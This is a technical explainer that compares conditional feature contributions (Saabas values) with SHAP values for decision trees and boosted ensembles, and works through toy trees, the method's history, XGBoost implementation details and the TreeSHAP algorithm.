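# Conditional Feature Contributions in Decision Trees and How They Differ from Shapley Values

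## What a decision tree stores and what an attribution has to explain

A decision tree predicts an outcome by putting each case through a series of tests on its features, the input variables that describe it. A feature attribution divides one such prediction among the features, in the units of the prediction. An analyst at a credit card company might use one when a customer asks why a fraud model flagged a transaction. Two methods are well known for trees. Conditional feature contributions (CFCs), which many papers call Saabas values, follow the case's path through the tree. SHAP values apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Both methods divide the same total, but they can give a feature different shares of it.

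### A tree with two splits

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy tree that predicts a disease risk score from two features, Fever and Cough. Suppose the training data contain 100 patients, 25 for each combination of the two symptoms. Patients with both symptoms have a risk of 80, and everyone else has a risk of 0.

The tree first tests for fever. Patients without one go straight to a leaf, an end point that carries a prediction, here 0. (The original also tests these patients for cough, but both answers lead to about 0, so one leaf is enough.) Patients with a fever are then tested for cough and reach a leaf with a prediction of either 0 or 80. Each test is a split. A split on a numerical feature compares its value with a threshold. The training algorithm picks the feature and threshold that best separate the outcomes,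 then repeats the search within each branch until further splitting no longer helps or it reaches some limit.

| Node | What happens there | Cover | Node value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (all patients) | split on Fever | 100 | 20 |
| Fever = No | leaf | 50 | 0 |
| Fever = Yes | split on Cough | 50 | 40 |
| Fever = Yes, Cough = No | leaf | 25 | 0 |
| Fever = Yes, Cough = Yes | leaf | 25 | 80 |

The cover of a node is the number (or total weight) of training samples that reach it. The node value is the average model output over those samples, which at a leaf is the prediction. An internal node's value is therefore the average of its two children's values, weighted by cover. This gives (25 × 0 + 25 × 80) / 50 = 40 for the patients with a fever and (50 × 0 + 50 × 40) / 100 = 20 at the root. The root value is the baseline, the expected output before any feature is known. Cover also lets a method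 average over both branches of a split when the feature tested there is unknown.

A patient with both symptoms follows the decision path root → Fever = Yes → Cough = Yes, whose node values are 20, 40 and 80.

A tree can make predictions without the 20 or the 40. The textbook formula for a tree includes only the leaves, and Saabas (2014) objected in the blog post *Interpreting random forests* that it omits the information along the path to the leaf. Software could omit it too, and Saabas contributed the change that made scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, store the values at all nodes. If a tree stores only covers and leaf predictions, the weighted average above gives the values at the other nodes.

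In *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013) define the value of a node in a classification tree as the fraction of its training samples that belong to a given class. This fraction is also the probability that a sample drawn at random from the node belongs to that class.

### Forests average their trees and boosted models add them

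People rarely deploy a single tree. A random forest grows hundreds, each on its own random draw from the training data, and at each split the algorithm may choose only from a random subset of the features. The trees grow as deep as they can, without pruning. For a numerical outcome the forest's prediction is the mean of its T trees' predictions:

F(x) = (1/T) · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x)]

The forest's baseline is likewise the mean of the root values, which differ between trees because each tree is trained on a different sample. Palczewska and colleagues give the example of a two-tree forest that distinguishes two species of iris. The proportion of *virginica* among the training plants is 3/7 at one root and 4/7 at the other, so the baseline is 0.5. One plant reaches a leaf with no *virginica* in both trees, so its predicted probability of being *virginica* is 0, and the features have to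 account for a drop of 0.5.

In the forests that Palczewska and colleagues describe, each tree casts one vote for the majority class in the leaf. A leaf where 60% of the samples are *virginica* has a node value of 0.6 but counts as a full vote for *virginica*, so sums based on node values no longer match the forest's score exactly. The equality that Palczewska and colleagues give between contributions and prediction therefore holds only if every leaf contains a single class. Marchese Robinson, Palczewska and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the Predictive Performance and Interpretability of Random Forest and Linear Models*, also considered forests that average the leaf fractions instead of counting votes. With that rule, the sums match the score whether or not the leaves are pure.

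Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. Each new tree learns to correct the error that the earlier ones left, and the model adds the trees' outputs to a starting constant c:

F(x) = c + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x)

A boosted model's baseline is c plus the sum of the root values. It is easy to divide by T by mistake, as one would for a forest. If Fever accounts for 2 points in each of 100 trees, it accounts for 2 points of a forest's prediction and 200 points of a boosted model's. A reader made this correction in the comments under Saabas's post and pointed to a worked example attached to Welling, Refsgaard and colleagues (2016), *Forest Floor Visualizations of Random Forests*. Welling and colleagues explain that the method still works for boosted trees because each split uses one feature and the trees' outputs add up. Another commenter noted that xgboostExplainer, an R package for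 boosted trees, expresses contributions in log-odds, not probabilities.

### The gap that the features have to share

For the patient with fever and cough the baseline is 20 and the prediction 80, so there are 60 points to hand out. In general an attribution assigns each feature i a number φᵢ such that

prediction − baseline = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where M is the number of features. This requirement is local accuracy. CFCs and SHAP values both meet it, and it settles very little. Giving Fever 30 and Cough 30 satisfies it. So does giving Fever 60 and Cough nothing, or Fever 100 and Cough −40. Choosing among these takes some further principle, and most of the disagreement between the two methods is about what that principle should be.

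The gap also depends on the choice of reference point. In a hospital where most patients have a fever, the average risk would be higher than 20, so the gap between that average and the same patient's 80 would be smaller. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and they include the reference point among the assumptions a study should report.

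Attribution is easy in a linear regression because each feature contributes its coefficient times its value, whatever the other features are. In a tree, a feature's contribution also depends on the rest of the input. A user of Saabas's software compared two houses that differed only in living area. The number of rooms contributed −96 for one house and −44 for the other, and latitude contributed −452 and −289. Saabas replied that changing a feature tested near the root can send a case down a branch that uses different features. So a negative contribution for one house is no evidence that the feature lowers prices in general.

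The decision path fully explains a prediction from a single small tree, as in "fever and cough, therefore 80", but it quickly becomes impractical for larger models. Saabas puts a tree of depth 10 at around 2,000 nodes, and a forest of 500 such trees would return 500 paths for every prediction, with up to 5,000 conditions in total. The same feature appears many times with different thresholds, sometimes pushing the prediction up and sometimes down. Pavlo Polishchuk, a chemist who helped to develop the path method, writes in *New methodologies of Machine-Learning modeling of complex chemical systems* (2024) that there is no straightforward way to combine the rule sets of many trees or to read a single variable's contribution off them. Welling and colleagues add that the rules don't show which of them cancel out. A forest can be reduced to fewer rules with some loss of accuracy, but hundreds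 may remain. Unlike rules, numerical contributions can be added across trees.

### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution for a single case is a local importance. A global importance describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and the global kind is much the older. Lundberg and colleagues list the usual ways to compute it:

- gain, which adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the training error or impurity (the mix of outcomes within a node);
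- split count, the number of times the trees split on the feature;
- permutation, which shuffles the feature's values across a test set and measures how much the model's error grows.

None of these measures has a sign, so they can show that a forest relies on a feature but not whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction for a particular patient.

Palczewska and colleagues give an example of what a global ranking misses. They trained a forest of 500 trees to separate malignant from benign breast tissue samples, and looked at two malignant samples that it classified correctly with only 70% and 77% of the votes. For these two, several of the features that usually favor a malignant classification favored a benign one. They were outweighed by three features that both gain and permutation had ranked as only moderately important. The evidence is a little circular, since the path method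 itself identified those three features, but a global ranking could not have raised the possibility that they mattered more for these samples.

Local attributions can also be combined into global ones, usually by averaging their absolute values over many cases. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that SHAP is now a common choice for both local and global attributions.

### Where the path method came from

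The literature is unclear about who invented the path method. The earliest publication that later accounts cite is Kuz'min, Polishchuk and colleagues (2011), *Interpretation of QSAR Models Based on Random Forest Methods*, published in *Molecular Informatics* that June. (QSAR models predict a compound's activity from its structure.) According to Polishchuk, the paper already had all the parts of the method: the average outcome at each node, the difference between parent and child credited to the variable used in the split, and the average root value as an intercept. The paper covered only regression. The group tested the method on a forest of 750 trees that predicted how strongly 347 compounds bind to a serotonin receptor. The contributions of molecular fragments correlated at 0.88 with those from a linear model of the same data.

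In August 2013, Palczewska and colleagues extended feature contributions to classification in a conference paper, *Interpreting random forest models using a feature contribution method*. They credit Kuz'min's group with the technique but note that it did not cover classification. Classes, unlike numbers, cannot be subtracted from one another, so they used class proportions instead.

Saabas's post followed in October 2014, and then *treeinterpreter*, a Python package that splits the predictions of scikit-learn's trees and forests into a "bias" (the baseline) and one contribution per feature. Asked in the comments about sources, Saabas called the idea independent work and mentioned having later learned of a paper on the same method. The post and the package made the method popular, and they were the sources later researchers found. Lundberg, Erion and Lee wrote in 2018 that Saabas's was the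 only tree-specific method they knew of for explaining individual predictions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) described it as "an unpublished heuristic approach", and the journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, kept the wording.

"Unpublished" is true of Saabas's own version. When a user asked for a paper to cite, a reply under a companion post said there was none and suggested citing the blog. But the method itself had been in print for eight years. Welling and colleagues credited both earlier groups in 2016, and Marchese Robinson and colleagues called it the "Kuz'min/Palczewska" approach. "Heuristic" seems fairer, because the early papers defended the method by showing that the contributions add up and that the results made sense on real data, rather than by deriving it from conditions that a fair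 division should meet.

The term "conditional feature contributions" has also changed meaning. Saabas used it in the title of a later post, *Random forest interpretation – conditional feature contributions* (2016), for a slightly different method that gives credit jointly to groups of features that occur together on a path. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, applied it to the original method, which credits one feature at a time, called that method Saabas's novel idea, and cited neither Kuz'min nor Palczewska. Loecher and Wu (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, then stated that "conditional feature contribution" and "Saabas value" are synonyms, which is how the term is used now.

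Lundberg and colleagues noticed how closely the method resembles a Shapley value, which earlier researchers had not. They describe a CFC as crediting each feature with the change in expected output when features become known in the order set by the decision path. A SHAP value averages that change over all possible orderings.

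## Computing contributions along the decision path

Computing a CFC takes the tree's node values and the path that the input follows. Palczewska and colleagues published the procedure as pseudocode for a forest. For one tree and one input x it comes down to this:

```
contribution[i] ← 0 for every feature i
node ← root
while node is not a leaf:
    i ← the feature that node tests
    child ← the branch that x's value of feature i selects
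    contribution[i] ← contribution[i] + value(child) − value(node)
    node ← child
return value(root) and all contributions
```

For the patient with fever and cough in the toy tree, the loop runs twice. The split on Fever raises the node value from 20 to 40, so Fever gets 20. The split on Cough raises it from 40 to 80, so Cough gets 40. A patient with a fever but no cough gets 20 for Fever and −40 for Cough, so the prediction is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, where the first 20 is the baseline. A patient without a fever reaches a leaf after one split, so Fever gets −20 and Cough gets 0 whether or not the patient coughs.

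A parent's value is the cover-weighted average of its children's values, so a split that changes the prediction raises it in one branch and lowers it in the other. Welling and colleagues point out that in a lopsided split, the prediction changes a lot in the small branch and very little in the large one. If 90 of 100 samples go left and lose 1 point each, the 10 that go right must gain 9 each. A feature with a rare value can therefore have a large contribution in the few cases that have that value and almost none elsewhere.

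### Why the contributions add up

Let v₀ be the root value, v₁ the value of the next node on the path, and so on down to the leaf value v_L. The sum of all the changes is

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_L − v_{L−1}) = v_L − v₀

When the changes along the path are added, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave the prediction minus the baseline. Grouping the changes by feature before adding them doesn't alter the total, so the CFCs satisfy local accuracy.

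Saabas's first post illustrates this with a tree of depth 3 that predicts house prices in the suburbs of Boston, in thousands of dollars. Loecher reproduces one of its paths:

| Feature at the split | Change | Node value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (root) | | 22.60 |
| RM, average number of rooms | −2.64 | 19.96 |
| LSTAT, share of lower-status residents | −5.04 | 14.92 |
| NOX, air pollution | −1.96 | 12.96 |

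The tree's actual prediction is 12.95, and the difference of 0.01 is due to rounding. No split on this path uses the distance from the city center, so its contribution stays at its initial value of zero.

The baseline is the same for every case, so it drops out when an analyst compares two groups. In *random forest interpretation with scikit learn*, Saabas compared two batches of the Boston data with mean predicted prices of 22.19 and 18.48. The differences between the batches' mean feature contributions added up to exactly 3.71, the gap between the two predictions, and LSTAT accounted for 2.80 of it.

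The proof doesn't depend on where the intermediate values come from. If someone mistyped the toy tree's 40 as 10, Fever would get −10 and Cough 70, and the total would still be 60. So a correct sum confirms only the values at the two ends of the path.

### Repeated splits and zero contributions

A feature that the tree tests twice on the same path collects both changes. The two-tree iris forest from Palczewska and colleagues has an example. In the second tree, the plant with a predicted probability of 0 passes three splits:

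- petal length takes the share of *virginica* from 4/7 to 1/4, a change of −9/28;
- sepal width takes it from 1/4 to 1/2, a change of +1/4;
- petal length takes it from 1/2 to 0, a change of −1/2.

Petal length gets −9/28 − 1/2 = −23/28 in this tree, and sepal width gets 1/4. Another plant follows the same path as far as the last split but then goes the other way, to a leaf where every sample is *virginica*. For that plant the two changes for petal length are −9/28 and +1/2, and the total of +5/28 conceals the fact that they point in opposite directions. (Repeated splits also complicate the idea that the path makes features known one at a time.)

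Neither tree tests sepal length or petal width, so both features get zero for all ten plants. But a feature can also get zero when the model did use it. For one plant, petal length contributes −3/7 in the first tree and +3/7 in the second, so its average contribution is zero.

A zero can even arise within a single tree. In *Random forest interpretation*, Saabas gives the example of exclusive or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5 at the root and remains 0.5 after the first split. The feature at the root therefore gets a contribution of zero and the other feature gets the entire change of 0.5 or −0.5, although the output depends equally on both. An analyst has to look at the paths to find out whether a model tested a feature for a given case.

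### From one tree to an ensemble

For a forest, the analyst runs the procedure on every tree and averages each feature's contributions. The first iris plant gets −3/7 for petal length in the first tree and −23/28 in the second, an average of −0.625. Sepal width gets 0 and 1/4, an average of 0.125. Adding these averages to the baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.625 + 0.125 = 0, the forest's prediction.

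For a boosted model, the analyst adds the trees' contributions instead of averaging them. Local accuracy holds in both cases because it holds for each tree and the analyst combines the contributions in the same way that the ensemble combines the predictions.

The widely used gradient boosting library XGBoost has this calculation built in. The 2021 version of its *cpu_predictor.cc* first fills in the mean value of every node, then follows the path in each tree. Because some boosted models weight their trees unequally, the code multiplies each tree's contributions by that tree's weight before adding them. The starting constant goes into a separate bias entry.

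A boosted model for K classes needs a separate set of trees for each class. XGBoost stores them in one interleaved list, so ELI5, a Python package for inspecting models, picks out every Kth tree before it computes the contributions for a class. Adding up contributions from the whole list would mix the scores of different classes.

### Which samples set the node values

A random forest usually trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is N rows drawn with replacement from a training set of N rows. On average, this leaves out about 37% of the rows, called the out-of-bag samples, and repeats some of the others. The node values are averages over the drawn rows, and a row drawn twice counts twice. For example, if three houses have prices of 10, 20 and 30, and the sample contains the first house twice and the third once, the root value is 16.7, although the average price in the training set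 is 20.

Averaging over many trees brings the baseline close to the training mean but rarely makes the two identical. In an example from Saabas's second post, the output labels the baseline "trainset prior", but two of its values are 0.262 and 0.378. The forest was trained on 100 plants, so each species' true share must be a multiple of 0.01. Averaging ten bootstrap samples of 100 plants would be expected to give multiples of 0.001, and scikit-learn's default at the time was ten trees.

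Welling and colleagues account for this difference by adding a node above the root for the full training set and assigning the step from there to the root to an artificial "feature 0". In their example tree, the training mean is 0 and the root value is 0.14. The step is usually small, but it can be large if the forest draws the classes in fixed proportions. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent and each tree trains on equal numbers of fraudulent and valid ones, the baseline is 0.5. The contributions then explain how far a prediction lies from 0.5 rather than why a transaction looks riskier than the usual 1%.

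The leaf values used to compute contributions must be the model's own. Recomputing every node value from the full training set changes the leaf values, but the model still predicts with the old ones, so the contributions no longer add up to its predictions.

A training case's contributions partly reflect its own outcome, noise included, because the case helped set the value of its leaf in every tree trained on it, and a leaf in a regression forest often holds five samples or fewer. Welling and colleagues avoid this by averaging a training case's contributions only over the trees for which it was out-of-bag, a correction that new cases don't need. The node values stay the same, but the contributions now add up to the out-of-bag prediction, which generally differs from the whole forest's prediction.

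In XGBoost, a node's cover is the total weight of its samples, which often differs from the number of samples. Each sample's weight is the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the current prediction. With squared error, every sample has a weight of 1. With the logistic loss for two classes, the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the earlier trees gave the sample. A sample at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 and one at p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, so the samples with the least certain predictions dominate the node values. The online tutorial *XGBoost* (2019) shows a tree with a total cover of 7,833.7, which can't be a count because it isn't a whole number.

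The tutorial also gives the formula for leaf values, w = −G/(H + λ), where G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives and λ is a penalty that shrinks the leaves toward zero. One can also apply this formula to internal nodes, but the result matches the cover-weighted average only when λ = 0. For example, with λ = 1, two leaves with H = 4 each and G = −4 and −12 have values of 0.8 and 2.4. Their average is 1.6, but the formula gives the parent a value of 16/9, or about 1.78. Both methods satisfy local accuracy, but they divide the credit differently. XGBoost uses the average to compute its contributions.

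### Probabilities and log-odds

In a classification tree, each node holds the share of each class. These shares add up to 1, so the changes at any split add up to zero across the classes. In Saabas's iris example, petal width adds 0.325 to the probability of the second species and subtracts 0.120 from the first and 0.205 from the third. With only two classes, the contributions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so reporting those for one class is enough.

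Boosted classifiers usually work in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The trees' outputs add up to a total in log-odds, which the logistic function turns into a probability. According to *predict.xgb.Booster.Rd*, a help file for XGBoost's R version, contributions in two-class classification are "log-odds deviations from bias".

These log-odds contributions cannot be converted into probabilities one at a time and still add up to the correct prediction. Suppose the baseline is 0 in log-odds, a probability of 0.5. If one feature contributes 2 and the others contribute nothing, the probability rises to 0.881, so a contribution of 2 would have to convert to 0.381. If two features contribute 2 each, the same conversion would add 0.762 to the baseline and give a probability of 1.262. The actual log-odds are 4, which is a probability of 0.982.

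The logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, so the effect of a contribution on the probability depends on what the other features have already contributed. Adding the features one by one gives 0.381 to whichever comes first and 0.101 to the other, although their contributions in log-odds are equal. Rescaling both by the same factor would give each 0.241 and preserve the total, but each feature's value would then depend on all the others. Rescaling also fails when positive and negative contributions cancel, because the factor is computed by dividing by their sum, which is zero.

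Log-odds contributions are easier to interpret as changes in odds than as changes in probability. A contribution of 2 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, regardless of the other features' contributions. Two such contributions raise even odds to about 55 to 1, or a probability of 0.982.

A boosted model's node values don't directly give contributions in probability, because the model applies the logistic function only after summing the outputs of all the trees. The SHAP library can attribute probabilities for tree models, but only with the interventional method, which fills in unknown features from a background dataset rather than using the tree's cover.

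### Errors and how to catch them

The basic test is to add the baseline and the contributions and compare the sum with the model's output. The documentation of *treeinterpreter* compares the sum first with the package's own prediction and then with the forest's. The second comparison matters more, since the first could succeed even if the package had processed the model incorrectly. For a classifier, the comparison has to use the predicted probabilities, because the forest's ordinary prediction is a class label.

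Small differences are normal with floating-point numbers. Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function* reports the error relative to the gap between prediction and baseline, which makes errors comparable across models but exaggerates them when the gap is close to zero.

When the sum is wrong, the pattern of the errors usually points to the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
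| The sum is negative or above 1, but the prediction is a probability | The contributions are in log-odds | Compare the sum with the raw score |
| The error is the same for every case | The baseline lacks a constant or has it on the wrong scale | Recompute the baseline from the root values and the starting constant |
| The contributions are too large or too small by a factor equal to the number of trees | The code adds where it should average, or the reverse | Run it on a model with one tree, then with two |
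| Only some cases are wrong | The code takes a wrong branch | Compare its leaves with those that the model reports |
| Every sum is right, but the contributions look odd | Internal node values are wrong | Average each feature's contributions over the training sample |

A user on XGBoost's forum, *XGBoost Python*, asked about SHAP values that didn't add up to the predicted value, probably because the two were on different scales. The user also asked what the bias was for. XGBoost returns it as an extra column after the features, and leaving it out would also make the sum wrong.

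XGBoost's starting constant is a common source of mismatched baselines. The library stores it as `base_score`, on the scale of the final prediction. XGBoost's documentation explains that in a two-class model, a `base_score` of 0.5 adds logit(0.5) = 0 to the raw score. Adding the stored 0.5 directly makes every sum too large by 0.5. For a stored value of 0.2, the correct constant is logit(0.2) ≈ −1.39. Users can also supply a different starting value for each row, called a base margin, so the baseline can vary by row.

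ELI5 uses the sum of the root values as its bias and doesn't add the starting constant, so its totals differ from the raw score whenever that constant isn't zero. According to a warning in the package, its explanations are only known to be correct for XGBoost versions before 2.0.

When a case follows the wrong branch, the cause is often a small difference in the splitting rule. In the pseudocode by Palczewska and colleagues, a value equal to the threshold goes left, whereas XGBoost sends only smaller values left. Missing values need a separate rule. ELI5 avoids the problem because it gets each case's leaf from the model and traces the path back up to the root.

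Some saved models lack the internal node values, but the analyst can rebuild them from the leaves upward if the covers are available. XGBoost's text export includes the covers only on request. In the Stack Overflow answer *internal node predictions of xgboost model*, Zelazny7 rebuilt the values this way and found that the resulting contributions exactly matched XGBoost's own path contributions.

If the covers are missing, recomputing them requires running the training data through the trees again. For a forest, this also requires a record of how many times each row appears in each tree's training sample. Sun's *Random Forest Prediction Decomposition and Feature Importance Measure* documents an R package that recomputes missing node information from such counts, and the package's examples set the training software to keep them.

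These rebuilt values need the last check in the table because the sum cannot reveal an error in them. Loecher notes that a feature's contributions in a tree add up to zero over the tree's own bootstrap sample, which must be true if each parent's value is the average of its children's values. In the toy tree with 40 mistyped as 10, Fever's contributions average −15 over the 100 patients and Cough's average +15. With the correct value, both averages are zero. For XGBoost, the average must use the same weights as the cover.

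## Computing Shapley values from the same tree

Computing a CFC requires only the node values on the decision path, but computing a SHAP value also requires averages that those nodes don't store, such as the toy tree's expected output for a patient who has a cough but whose fever status is unknown. The tree's covers and leaf predictions are sufficient to calculate these averages.

### What the tree predicts when some features are unknown

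The value function f_x(S) gives the expected output when only the features in the set S have known values. Lundberg and colleagues compute it by walking down the tree from the root. At a split on a known feature, they follow the branch that the input x takes. At a split on an unknown feature, they explore both branches and average the results, weighted by cover:

```
value(node):
    if node is a leaf: return its prediction
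    i ← the feature that node tests
    if i is in S: return value(the child that x's value of i selects)
    return [cover(left) · value(left) + cover(right) · value(right)] / cover(node)
```

For the patient with fever and cough, there are four possible sets:

- If both features are unknown, the walk averages over every split and returns the root value, 20.
- If only Fever is known, the walk takes the Fever = Yes branch and averages the leaves below it, 0 and 80, to get 40.
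- If only Cough is known, the walk has to average at the root. The branch without fever gives 0 and the branch with fever leads to 80, so the result is again 40.
- If both are known, the walk follows the decision path to 80.

The original version of this tree, which Lundberg and colleagues call Model A, has four leaves of equal cover and gives the same four values. The third value is the only one the path method doesn't compute, because the tree has no node for "all patients who cough".

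### Averaging over orderings

A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contribution over all orderings. Lundberg and colleagues write it in their 2019 paper as

φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ_R [f_x(P ∪ {i}) − f_x(P)]

where M is the number of features, R runs over all M! orderings, and P is the set of features that come before i in the ordering R. With two features there are only two orderings:

| Ordering | Fever's contribution | Cough's contribution |
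|---|---|---|
| Fever, then Cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then Fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

The first row contains the CFCs, since this tree tests for fever first. Each row adds up to 60, so the average does too. The two symptoms play the same role in the model. Whichever comes second gets the larger share because the risk reaches 80 only when both are present.

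Lundberg and colleagues tested which division people consider natural by showing Model A to 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were not selected for expertise in machine learning. They told the participants that a person's risk had risen from 20 to 80 and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer participants gave more to Fever, and fewer still gave more to Cough, as the CFCs do. This supports SHAP values only modestly, because an equal split is an easy choice when the two symptoms are interchangeable.

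Many orderings lead to the same calculation, because a feature's marginal contribution depends on which features came before it but not on their order. Grouping these orderings gives the subset form of the formula:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S)]

Here S runs over all sets of features that don't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains the weight as the proportion of orderings in which the features in S come first, followed immediately by i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

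*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the weights for three features. For feature 1, they are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {2}, 1/6 for {3} and 1/3 for {2, 3}. Each weight is the fraction of the six orderings in which exactly the features in that set come before feature 1. The weights for each set size add up to 1/3, or to 1/M with M features. An unweighted average over the subsets would give the middle sizes more influence, because there are more subsets of those sizes.

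### Credit for features that the path never tests

For a patient who coughs but has no fever, the CFCs are −20 for Fever and 0 for Cough, but the SHAP values are −30 and +10. If Cough comes first in the ordering, it raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and Fever then lowers it to 0. If Fever comes first, it lowers the expected risk from 20 to 0, and Cough then adds nothing.

Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, consider this a fault in explanations of single predictions, because they think a feature the model didn't use for a case should get zero for that case. In a forest of 10,000 trees that predicted the course of breast cancer from gene expression, they found that some features had SHAP values as large as the average feature's for a given patient, even though no tree tested them for that patient.

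Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove a similar result for a model that switches between two formulas depending on the sign of one feature. Features that appear only in the unused formula still get credit, even when all features are independent. They conclude that SHAP values are not truly local.

Whether the +10 is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. If you don't yet know whether the patient has a fever, a cough is evidence of risk, and in the SHAP values the absence of fever outweighs that evidence. But if the explanation is meant to describe what the tree did with this patient, the cough's contribution should be zero, because the tree never tested for a cough.

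Campbell and colleagues get that zero by changing the value function while still averaging over orderings. Their method, Eject, stops at the first split on an unknown feature and returns the value of that node. For the patient with both symptoms, Eject returns 20 when only Cough is known, because it stops at the root, which splits on Fever. The Shapley values are then 40 for Fever and 20 for Cough, the reverse of the CFCs. So averaging over orderings doesn't guarantee the two features equal Shapley values unless the value function also treats them alike.

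### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the subsets

The direct calculation runs the tree walk for every subset of the features. A model with M features has 2^M subsets, so a model with 100 features has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each walk can visit all L leaves of a tree. For T trees and all M features, Lundberg and colleagues give the total running time as O(TLM2^M), meaning that the number of steps grows in proportion to that product.

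TreeSHAP goes through the leaves instead and works out how much each one contributes across all subsets. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) writes the value function in a form that makes this easier to follow. Each leaf contributes its prediction multiplied by one factor for every feature tested on the way to it:

- For a known feature, the factor is 1 if x passes all the tests on that feature along the leaf's path, and 0 otherwise.
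- For an unknown feature, the factor is the share of cover that the splits on that feature send toward the leaf.

In the toy tree, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has a nonzero prediction, so it alone determines the SHAP values. For a patient with both symptoms, each feature's factor is 1/2 when unknown and 1 when known, so knowing Fever raises Fever's factor by 1/2. When Fever is added, Cough is unknown in one of the two orderings and already known in the other, so Cough's factor averages 3/4. Fever's SHAP value is therefore 80 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 30, as before.

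Features that don't appear on a leaf's path can't affect that leaf's contribution. Laberge and Pequignot prove that dropping such features leaves the Shapley values of the others unchanged. This is why TreeSHAP's running time depends mainly on the depth of the trees and hardly at all on the total number of features.

Longer paths require more bookkeeping because a subset's weight depends on its size. Suppose the disease also involves a rash, all eight combinations of symptoms are equally common, and only patients with all three have a risk of 80. The baseline is now 10. To find Fever's SHAP value for a patient with all three symptoms, TreeSHAP needs the combined factors of the other two features for each subset size:

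| Known before Fever | Combined factors, added up | Weight per subset | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Cough nor Rash | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| One of them | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Both | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The products add up to 7/12, so Fever gets 80 × 1/2 × 7/12 ≈ 23.3. The other two symptoms get the same, and together the three account for the 70 points between the baseline and the prediction. The algorithm has to keep a separate total for each subset size because each size has its own weight.

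As TreeSHAP descends the tree, it updates these totals with a step called EXTEND each time the path reaches a new feature. The reverse step, UNWIND, removes a feature from the totals. TreeSHAP uses it when a path tests the same feature again, to replace the old factor with the combined one. It also uses UNWIND at each leaf, removing the features one at a time to get the totals for the others. Sarpong and Commey describe the running totals as a polynomial. In the example it is (1/2 + t)² = 1/4 + t + t², where the power of t is the subset size.

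Removing one feature takes at most about D steps, where D is the depth of the tree, and a leaf has at most D features to remove. Each leaf therefore takes O(D²) time, and the total is O(TLD²). Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. They checked the algorithm against the direct calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. CFCs still need less computation, since following 1,000 paths takes at most 10,000 steps. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes newer Shapley algorithms that need only O(LD) time per tree.

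The results also depend on what counts as one feature. Models often represent a categorical variable, such as a person's occupation, as several yes-or-no columns, and analysts commonly add the columns' SHAP values to get a single value for the variable. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum generally differs from the SHAP value of the variable treated as one feature. In their simulated example, the two values often had opposite signs.

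The three-symptom tree has the same problem on a smaller scale. Cough and Rash together get about 46.7 as separate features but 45 when merged into one, and Fever's share rises from 23.3 to 25. CFCs don't have this problem because each change in node value belongs to one split, so a merged feature's CFC is the sum of the separate features' CFCs.

### Two ways to fill in unknown features

The tree walk described so far is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which uses the tree's cover to average over unknown features. The interventional version uses a background dataset instead. For each background row, it takes the known features from x and the unknown ones from the row, then runs the model on the result. The value function is the average of these outputs.

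With a single background row, the SHAP values explain why the model scores one case higher than another. The patient with both symptoms has 80 more points of risk than a patient with neither, and each symptom gets 40. The difference from a patient with only a fever is also 80 points, but Cough gets all of it. Averaging over the four types of patient in the toy data gives each symptom 30 points, the same as the path-dependent version.

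The two versions agree here because fever and cough are independent in the toy data. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, note that this holds in general for independent features. When features are correlated, the results can differ. Suppose that of the 100 patients 40 have both symptoms, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. The tree and its predictions stay the same, but the baseline is now 32. For the patient with both symptoms:

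| Value function | Nothing known | Fever known | Cough known | Both known | SHAP values (Fever, Cough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional expectation | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 24, 24 |
| Path-dependent | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | 36, 12 |
| Interventional | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 24, 24 |

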